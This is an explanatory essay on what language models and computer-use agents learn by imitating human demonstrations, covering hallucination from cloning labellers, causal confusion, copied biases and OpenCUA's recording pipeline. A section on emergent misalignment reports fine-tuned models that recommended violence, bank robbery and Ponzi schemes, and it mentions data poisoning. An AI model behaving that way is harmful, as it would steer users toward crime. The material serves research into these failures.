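The policy with the lowest expected loss gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.1 and each of the four years 0.225. Its loss is −(0.1 · log 0.1 + 0.9 · log 0.225), or about 1.57. A more honest policy might give "I don't know" a probability of 0.96 and each year 0.01. Its loss is 4.15, so training pushes the model away from it.

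On 100 new questions of this kind, the cloned model gives about 22 right answers and 68 wrong ones, and declines 10 times. The labellers made no false statements. The model is well calibrated in one sense, because its probabilities are exactly right given the information it has, but the reader sees only the year it wrote, not the probability it gave that year.

Suppose the model knows the year for every question, but the labellers found only 40% of those years. If the model imitates the labellers as closely as possible, it will answer "I don't know" to 60 out of every 100 questions, even though it knows the answers.

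Labellers could fix the first case by writing "I don't know" for every library whose date the model hasn't learned. They would need a list of what that particular model has learned, and the list would change with the next model. Reinforcement learning could also fix it. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, the cloned policy averages −0.45 and a policy that always declines gets 0. The model would learn to decline, but only because the score penalises wrong answers.

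### Observing an action and choosing one

A guess can do more damage once it becomes part of the model's own input. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this problem self-delusion and explain it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone who sees the expert open box 1 can conclude that it holds the prize.

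A model that is trained on recordings of the expert but not told where the prize is opens each box half the time. If it then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain it has picked the right box, even when it has picked the wrong one.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that gets opened. Bayes' rule gives:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / P(a)

When the expert opens box 1, P(a | θ) is 1 for θ = 1, and both P(θ) and P(a) are 1/2, so the probability that the prize is in box 1 rises to 1. When the model chooses, its choice doesn't depend on θ, so P(a | θ) equals P(a), the two cancel, and the probability stays at 1/2. Ortega and colleagues write do(a) for an action the model chose itself, a notation from the theory of causation, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ). The model can learn from what it finds in the box, but not from having chosen to open it.

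Over several steps, the mistake can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Seeing the expert pull arm 3 therefore multiplies the odds that arm 3 is best by six, and seeing the pull lose divides them by three. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, a losing pull of arm 3 doubles the odds, raising the probability that it is best from 20% to 33%. The correct calculation counts only the loss, which lowers the probability to about 8%.

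In two of three simulated runs, a model that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm. In one of them, it pulled the same bad arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. In three runs with the correct calculation, the model ended up mostly pulling the best arm.

A language model can make the same mistake because it reads its own words in the same form as everyone else's. Once it has written that a library opened in 1911, the text looks like the work of someone who had looked up the date, and the most likely continuation is what such a person would write next. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

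Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, lets the model act, then has the expert reveal what they would have done, and applies the loss to the expert's answer. This is close to DAgger, but the reason for it is different. DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the demonstrator, but a larger model or dataset doesn't remove the bias from a hidden fact. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't rule out this bias, because it assumes that the demonstrator acts on a state the model can also see.

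Ortega and colleagues left open how to remove the bias using recordings alone. A recording can't show what would have happened, given the same hidden fact, if the model had acted differently from the demonstrator. But the bias may be negligible when observations quickly reveal that fact. For example, an agent that can read the customer's postcode on the page doesn't need to infer it from what it has just typed.

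Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study an intermediate case where the learner sees the hidden fact through imperfect measurements. For example, doctors act on a patient's real condition, but the records contain readings from particular devices. Cloning from the readings is reasonable if the model will work in the same setting. In a hospital whose devices are calibrated differently, the learned link between readings and treatments can be wrong, and more recordings from the first hospital do not correct it. Their method estimates what the doctor would most often do in a given observed state across the range of hidden conditions. It needs no further access to the expert, but it requires assumptions about how the readings relate to the condition. Their test used partly simulated patient data.

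### When more input makes the clone worse

Giving the model everything the demonstrator could see closes the knowledge gap, but *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that it can also make the model perform worse. The paper describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings, one with a view of the road and the dashboard, and the other with a view of only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions in the recordings well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes.

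This is causal confusion, in which the policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action instead of what prompted it. In an early case, ALVINN used the ditch to determine how to steer.

An agent that operates software can make the same mistake with its own last action. Suppose a clerk scrolls ten times to find a customer in a long list and then clicks on the name. Of the ten actions after the first, nine repeat the previous one. A policy that ignores the page and repeats its last action is therefore right 90% of the time on the recordings, but when it runs on its own, it scrolls past the customer and never clicks. A policy that reads the names would have an even lower loss, but repetition is easier to learn, and once the network has learned it, only one step in ten still has an error to correct. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*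 (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

de Haan and colleagues produced the effect deliberately in Atari games by printing a number for the previous action in a corner of the screen. In Pong, the network that saw the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the network that didn't, yet scored lower when it played. They also cite an experiment with a simulated car in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path had a lower validation error than one without it, at 0.83 against 0.99. However, it drove little more than half as far and needed more than twice as many interventions.

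To find the real causes, de Haan and colleagues train a single network with random parts of its input masked, so that it contains a policy for every possible selection of inputs. They then either ask the expert about the states in which these policies disagree most, or let the policies act and compare their rewards. Asking the expert in this way takes far fewer questions than DAgger. But *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* points out that the test environments were simple and had the misleading clue added on purpose. Its own method needs only recordings, but it assumes that the previous action is the misleading clue.

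Deleting the history wouldn't be enough for a computer-use agent. A highlighted button or the cursor position can reveal the last action, and the agent needs some history to track which steps it has finished. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes causal confusion as an unsolved hazard and reports that each instance has needed either its own fix or expensive queries to the expert. The instances include general-purpose robot policies that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Some researchers attribute the whole problem to distribution shift instead, but that explanation doesn't provide a general fix.

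### Does fine-tuning on new facts cause false answers?

Gekhman and colleagues tested the conjecture about missing knowledge on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collected 170 answers per question, and counted a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. For example, its answers about where Benedict is included Louisiana and Texas but never Hubbard County, the correct answer.

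They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, before the model had learned many of them, but they did a lot of harm after 50 passes. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. On the facts the base model had known best, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

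A simple formula fitted the results closely:

accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage.

The most affected questions were ones the model could previously answer, which suggests forgetting as well as guessing. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the drop in smaller models and compared possible causes. If the damage came from cloning the habit of answering without knowledge, the names in the new facts shouldn't matter. The researchers assigned invented places to real countries, giving some places realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After a million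 new facts with realistic names, accuracy on known facts had dropped 39 percentage points from its peak, but with random identifiers the drop was at most four points at any scale.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with old facts about similar things. They reduced the damage by penalising the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier version. In their main experiment, this cut the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

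This is good evidence about forgetting, but Gao's argument concerns questions the model could never answer, and Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure those. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) mentions a more relevant finding from 2024, that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers that accompanied unfamiliar questions in training. The model should therefore guess if those answers were confident and decline if they were admissions of ignorance.

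In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested demonstrations matched to the model's knowledge. They split volunteers' written answers into separate claims and questioned the base model about each one. A claim counted as known if the model could recall it when asked in several different ways. Another model then rewrote the answers to keep only chosen claims. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on three versions of the data, each with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, but a different share of known claims. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people.

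| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Correct claims | Share of claims that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, yet the first refused 214 biographies and the last only 4. This fits Gao's argument well. When the training answers contain only what the model knows, refusals coincide with gaps in its knowledge, so it can learn to refuse when it doesn't know. However, the comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and the average length of the training answers also varied.

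Matching the demonstrations to the model has drawbacks. When Becker and colleagues applied their method to the full dataset, the share of correct claims in the biographies rose from 36% to 56%, but the number of correct claims fell by half. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. A cheaper method, which replaces the volunteers' answers with the base model's own, didn't help, perhaps because those answers contain the base model's errors. *PRISM* (2026) lists other remedies, including teaching a model to abstain and filtering out examples that are unfamiliar to it.

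### The rival account

Kalai and colleagues explain false answers without reference to what labellers know. In their account, the errors begin in pretraining and would occur even if the training text contained no mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues consider how well the model's probabilities could separate true statements from false ones, and prove that, approximately:

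rate of false statements ≥ 2 · rate of misclassified statements

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" is not subject to this bound, but it fits the training text badly, just as the honest policy in the library example had a high loss.

Later training could remove these guesses, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward them. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess in the library example scores 0.25 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess averages −0.5. If a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1+c). Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because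 a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

The pretraining half of this account is close to Gao's argument, since pretraining is also cloning and the person who wrote down a birthday usually knew it. The two accounts differ on why guessing persists after later training, and therefore on whether to change the demonstrations or the scoring. Both could be right. Becker and colleagues show that demonstrations matter when fine-tuning is the only training after pretraining, while Kalai and colleagues explain why reinforcement learning may fail to correct the guessing if its reward resembles an ordinary exam.

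### How often leading models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the independent company Artificial Analysis, measures guessing with a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rate, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong, which gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%.

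A high rate doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are false. Fable 5.2 often guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but this happens on comparatively few questions. Conversely, LFM3-1.7B, a small model, had one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The questions are also unusually hard. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes filtering them to challenge the best models and having models answer without search tools. Companies' own figures can also change. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model a hallucination rate of 4.2% in an early version of its launch announcement and 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune (2026).

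These figures cannot show how much of the guessing comes from cloning, because leading models go through pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and any of these stages can change how often a model guesses. Becker and colleagues measured the effect of the later stages in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning it refused 9 of the 500 biographies. It refused 200 after training on preferences between answers, and 229 after reinforcement learning, while the share of correct claims rose from 31% to 52%. To isolate the effect of cloning in a leading model, its developer would have to train versions that differ only in their demonstrations.

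## Which of the demonstrators' errors and biases are copied

The labellers in the library example made no false statements, but real demonstrators press the wrong button, share misconceptions and have habits of their own. Training rewards the clone for matching all of this as much as for matching good work. If 70% of clerks choose the right country for a certain customer and 30% choose the same wrong one, the clone learns to choose them in the same proportions.

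How much harm this does depends on the kind of error, and on how the program picks an action from the clone's probabilities.

### Four kinds of error

Scattered mistakes differ from clerk to clerk. One clerk chooses Spain instead of Portugal, another leaves a digit out of the postcode, and the next week both clerks fill in those fields correctly.

Shared mistakes are mistakes that many clerks make in the same place. For example, when a customer gives a date of birth as 3/4/1990 and means 3 April, most of the clerks enter 4 March.

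Differences of style or opinion aren't mistakes. Some clerks write "Street" where others write "St", and clerks may disagree about which complaints are urgent.

The last kind of bias comes from the choice of demonstrators and tasks. If a company records only one office, and only while it handles private customers, the clone will copy that office's habits and have no examples of how to enter a business customer, even if every recording is faultless.

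### Sampling or taking the most likely action

A program can sample the clone's actions in proportion to their probabilities, or it can always take the most likely action. If 70% of clerks choose the right country, a perfect clone is right 70% of the time when the program samples. It is always right when the program takes the most likely action, because that is the one most clerks choose.

Always choosing the demonstrators' most common answer increases errors when the majority is wrong. If 60% of clerks misread the date, a clone that samples answers in proportion to their frequency is wrong 60% of the time, while a clone that always picks the most common answer is wrong every time.

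The right option can still be the most common choice when most clerks make errors. If 60% of clerks choose wrongly but split evenly among six wrong options, each of those options gets 10% and the right one gets 40%.

Most language models run somewhere between these extremes, using a setting called the temperature, τ:

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its learned probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it almost always picks the most likely action. In the country example, the probability of the right choice rises from 70% at τ = 1 to 84% at τ = 0.5 and 97% at τ = 0.25. In the misread date example, it falls from 40% to 31% and then 16%.

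A low temperature usually helps where clerks differ in style, such as in how they write "Street", because it makes the clone more consistent, but it can hide real differences of opinion. If 55% of clerks would mark a late delivery as urgent, a clone that takes its most likely action marks every late delivery as urgent.

Neither method corrects for recordings that over-represent one group of people. Suppose half of a company's clerks work in the north, where 80% treat late deliveries as urgent, and half in the south, where 10% do. Overall, 45% of clerks treat them as urgent. But if 80% of the demonstrators come from the north, 66% of the demonstrators will treat them as urgent, and so will the vote, even though most clerks don't.

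### Chess players and their clone

A clone can outperform everyone it copied if their mistakes are scattered enough. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They drew three training sets from about a billion human games on the website Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500, and trained a separate network on each set.

Each network had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, forfeiting any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500.

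Lowering the temperature was essential. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the demonstrators contribute equally in every situation, a perfect clone that samples without a lowered temperature can't beat the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

A weak player may play sensibly for twenty moves and then give away the queen. Different players blunder in different ways, so sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most common move, removes the blunders. For the network trained on the weakest players, cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position and by more than 5 in some. Most of the gain came from a few positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%.

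The third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random errors, but that this isn't true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. The better players would then mostly share the same mistakes, such as failing to understand a type of position. They also found that moves in common positions varied less when the rating limit was higher, which supports this explanation. But three networks are thin evidence, and a small network that isn't given the board position may reach its own limit at around 1,500.

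### Demonstrators who know different things

Besides voting, a clone can outperform its demonstrators by learning from specialists, as long as they mostly demonstrate what they are good at (*A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose one clerk is an expert on tax forms and another on customs forms. Each gets 90% right in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each averages 70%. If each field's expert provides 80% of its demonstrations, a clone that only samples gets 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.5, or 82%, in both fields. The clone beats both clerks' averages without a vote. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof because the clerks no longer contribute equally. If the company hands out forms at random, the clone gets 70%, and if it gives 80% of them to the wrong clerk, the clone gets 58%.

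Abreu and colleagues express the condition as a formula. For the clone to beat two experts a and b, the following average over test questions x has to be positive:

E[ (r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g_a(x) − g_b(x)) ] > 0

Here r is how well an expert does on the question and g is the share of the question's demonstrations that the expert provides. In the example, the product is 0.4 · 0.6, or 0.24, in both fields.

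To test these ideas, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and fine-tuned small language models on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model got more than 80% right when it gave its most likely answer, but was only about as accurate as a single expert when it sampled at a temperature of 1. In a separate test of specialisation, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts, yet the model came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts who mainly wrote about what they knew.

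A third test used questions that no single expert could answer, for example because one knew who wrote a book and another knew where that author was born. The model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on how often names occurred. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. A clone can therefore answer questions that none of its demonstrators could, at least in a simple simulation where a program distributes the experts' errors at random. Real experts' errors aren't distributed this way, and non-experts often share the same false belief.

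On long tasks, there may be hardly any clean examples of the later steps to vote on, which is the problem Sriraman and colleagues identified with noisy recordings.

### Where a model's cognitive biases come from

People also have systematic biases in their judgement. For example, they may prefer a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to the same treatment described as having a 10% death rate. Language models show many of the same biases, which could come from pretraining or fine-tuning, since both train the model to imitate human writing.

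Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping datasets. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its usual instruction dataset and on the other's. They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked a model what percentage it would allocate to some purpose, with and without first asking whether it meant to allocate more than 74%. They used the difference between the answers to score the bias from −1 to 1.

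Models that shared their pretraining had more similar bias scores than models that shared a fine-tuning dataset, which suggests that the fine-tuning demonstrations were not the main source of bias. On a measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and grouping them at random scored 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

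A score of 0.104 is still low, which means much of the variation had other causes. Changing only the random seed moved some biases from near zero to quite high values.

One result suggests that the two stages interact, with fine-tuning bringing out a bias and the model mainly determining its direction. Before fine-tuning, neither model showed much belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. Fine-tuning each model on its usual dataset moved OLMo's score on one test of this bias from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo versions still scored negative and most T5 versions still scored positive.

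A developer who hires less biased demonstrators for the fine-tuning stage may therefore see little improvement. However, Itzhak and colleagues can't attribute the biases to the people who wrote the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a few thousand demonstrations can change a model's character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. They called this emergent misalignment. A model trained on secure code didn't show it.

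Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When asked for ten ways to make money fast, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

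None of the demonstrations involved bank robbery, and the model could have achieved a low loss by learning only to give bad answers about cars.

### Copying the kind of person who would do it

The most developed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write as many different characters, and fine-tuning makes some of them more prominent. Becoming more like a malicious or sarcastic character is an easy way to reduce the loss, because it raises the probability of thousands of bad answers about cars at once. The model would then also answer questions on other subjects, such as how to get money, as that character would.

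A simplified calculation shows why a few examples might be enough. Suppose the model initially treats its answers as 99% likely to come from a careful programmer and 1% from a malicious one. When a user asks for ordinary code, the careful programmer leaves a security hole 5% of the time and the malicious one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the programmer is malicious rises to 15% after one insecure example, 77% after two and 98% after three. If the user had asked for insecure code to show to a class, both programmers would have supplied it equally often, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

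Betley and colleagues tested a version of this second case by keeping the insecure code but changing the requests so that the user wanted it for teaching. Broad misalignment did not appear. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a study of how training prompts affect what a model learns, found that these "educational" models wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original requests. The models generalised differently because the context implied a different motive for the same code.

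Wang and colleagues looked for the characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It separated all the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Artificially strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, so the feature helps cause misalignment.

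*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) hypothesises a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour that earlier training added. But Wang and colleagues found that the same fine-tuning produced about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in one that had. Both explanations could be partly true. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning partly predicts how badly it will answer afterwards. As with cognitive biases, the behaviour that fine-tuning brings out seems to depend on what is already in the model.

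### Honest mistakes are different

The bad examples in these experiments came from a model instructed to be wrong. Ordinary human errors had a much weaker effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure functions from public code repositories and on people's wrong answers to maths questions. Some of these models gave alarming answers, but those models were also rambling and confused, and models trained on correct human answers had nearly the same problem. Among models that stayed coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active.

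The persona account would predict this, since careful people also make honest mistakes. But human authorship may matter less than the form of the text. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the material behind the misaligned features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did. Perhaps the model learns what villains are like from the stories, but learns to act like one only from answers in the assistant's own voice.

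### How widespread is the effect?

The original result was real but smaller than it looked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on the 48 questions they had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as the comparison. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so consistently in both of their training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure coding task before their other behaviour got significantly worse, so stopping early avoided most of the misalignment.

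Other datasets affect smaller models too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. Their score is the increase in the rate of bad behaviour, as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

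Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose deception rate rose from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. The average score over all datasets and behaviours was 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Model size made no clear difference. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero, so the content of the answers caused the higher scores.

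Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its score may reflect lost competence. Qwen may have seemed immune only because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture unchanged. The standard eight questions also missed a good deal of misalignment. After training on insecure code, none of the eight models gave misaligned answers to them, yet Domingues and colleagues measured a score of 0.18 for discrimination.

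### How many bad demonstrations does it take?

Most training questions come with an answer from only one demonstrator, so the model has to generalise from a mixture of good and bad answers to different questions. If many demonstrators answered each question, a small share of wrong answers would be harmless at a low temperature, because the model would nearly always give the most common answer.

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, and 75% for code. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% in both cases, when behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a lower threshold for GPT-4o, whose safety and technical performance dropped sharply when 10% of the training data was wrong.

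These thresholds come from different data and tests, and neither is a safe limit. Wang and colleagues point out that deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller shares.

Errors in the prompts appear to matter less than errors in the answers, because the loss is computed only on the answers. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 80.6% on school mathematics after training on intact instructions and 80.0% after training with every instruction garbled. But it had scored 79.9% before this training, so there was little improvement for garbled instructions to reduce.

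### What filters, scores and guidelines can remove

Developers have several ways of cleaning up demonstrations, and each works on some kinds of error and not on others.

| Kind of error | Checking the result | Keeping what most demonstrators agree on | Written guidelines | Changing who demonstrates, and what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | Removes those that spoil the result | Removes most | Prevent some | Helps if several people do each task |
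| Shared mistakes | Removes them if the check is independent | Makes them universal | Prevent those the authors foresee | Helps if the new people don't share them |
| Style and opinion | Little effect | Leaves only the majority's | Impose the authors' choice | Changes the mixture |
| Choice of people and tasks | Can make it worse | Can make it worse | Little effect | Corrects it directly |

The most reliable way to filter demonstrations is to check their results, where a program can do so. If the customer database already holds Ana Silva's true date of birth, the check catches the misread date no matter how many clerks made the same mistake. But if the person who wrote the check misreads dates the same way, it passes every wrong record and rejects the right ones. A check also passes demonstrations that reach a correct result despite bad habits, such as the loops in the bug-fixing experiments.

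Filtering by success can also create a new bias, because demonstrators fail more often at hard tasks. Suppose half of the recordings show forms for private customers and half show forms for businesses, and clerks get 95% of the private forms right but only 30% of the business forms. After filtering, business forms make up only 24% of the recordings. The clone then gets less practice with the business forms, where it needs the most, unless the developer collects more of them.

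Where no such check exists, developers often have several people or another model judge quality. Agreement is good evidence against a slip but no evidence against a misconception. In the date example, deleting every recording that differs from the majority would raise the error rate in the data from 60% to 100%.

A model can score demonstrations for traits as well as errors. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes earlier work that used persona vectors, which are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to a character trait, to find the training examples that would give a model that trait. Wang and colleagues' finding at 5% suggests that such signals can reveal a problem before it appears in the model's answers, but someone still has to know which trait to look for.

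Written guidelines take effect before the demonstrations are recorded. Telling clerks to write "Street" in full can remove a difference of style, and telling them to treat 3/4 as 3 April can remove a shared mistake. But if a guideline is wrong, every conscientious clerk will make a mistake that was previously occasional. On questions of opinion, guidelines replace the clerks' views with the guideline writer's. That may be better, since the choice is at least explicit and other people can object to it.

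Sometimes the developer can keep a faulty demonstration and change its prompt. A second 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting* adds a request for the fault to each training prompt, so that the model learns to produce the fault only on request. This is the same idea as requesting insecure code for teaching, and both methods can leave a model misaligned under some harmless prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested a version of GPT-4.1 that had learned from insecure code under an instruction to be malicious and evil. The model still gave misaligned answers under several harmless instructions. The models trained on insecure code for teaching also gave a small share of misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity.

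A developer can correct for bias in the choice of demonstrators by reweighting the recordings. In the example of the late deliveries, southern clerks provide 20% of the recordings but make up 50% of the staff, so each of their recordings should count 2.5 times and each northern one 0.625 times. This restores the true figure of 45%. Choosing tasks deliberately can also help. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) found that selecting training examples by the skills they exercise worked better than selecting them at random. But reweighting can't make up for a kind of task that nobody recorded, so if no recordings include business customers, someone has to make some that do.

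## How recorded computer use becomes training data

A clerk entering an expense claim of 38.50 euros for a taxi takes six actions: clicking on the amount field, typing the figure, opening the category menu, scrolling down the list, choosing "Travel" and pressing Submit. A program that records the screen, mouse and keyboard captures a video and about 300 input events in the same few seconds. Before a model can learn from this recording, a developer has to decide what counts as one action, which video frame shows the state the clerk acted on, and how the model should write the action.

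OpenCUA is a public set of tools, recordings and models that covers the whole process. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it in enough detail to follow the expense claim through every step.

### From 294 events to seven training examples

Suppose the raw log of the claim looks like this:

| Raw events | Action after reduction |
|---|---|
| 74 mouse movements, then button down and up on the amount field | Click |
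| Press and release of 3, 8, full stop, 5 and 0 | Type "38.50" |
| 81 mouse movements, then button down and up on the category menu | Click |
| 4 turns of the mouse wheel | Scroll down by 4 |
| 22 mouse movements, then button down and up on "Travel" | Click |
| 95 mouse movements, then button down and up on Submit | Click |

OpenCUA's software keeps only the start and end points of a mouse movement that leads to a click or a drag. It adds up wheel turns in the same direction, joins consecutive key presses into text, and turns key combinations such as Ctrl+C into a single hotkey action. A typical recording contains thousands of events, while the reduced versions average 18.6 actions. Without this reduction, most of the loss would come from predicting the pointer's path, and each task would involve far more steps.

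Reducing the recording to a list of actions also removes the clerk's pauses. If the clerk stops for twenty seconds to check the receipt before typing a figure, the list looks the same as if they had typed the figure from memory.

Next, the software pairs each action with a frame from the video. In the last frame before the mouse button goes down, the pointer is already on the amount field, so a model trained on that frame could get a low loss by learning to click wherever the pointer is. On its own, it would then click again where it last clicked. This is the same problem as with the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. OpenCUA avoids it by going back to the moment when the mouse began to move, then searching further back for the last frame that looks different.

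After the last click, the software adds the confirmation page as a final state, paired with an action that ends the task and reports success. The claim therefore gives seven training examples.

The model's input at each step is the instruction, the most recent screenshots (normally three) and a short description of each earlier action. For the first step of the claim, the text it has to write would look like this:

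> Thought: The claim form is open and the amount field is empty. I need to enter 38.50, so I should click on this field first.
>
> Action: Click on the amount field.
>
> Code: pyautogui.click(x=0.600, y=0.350)

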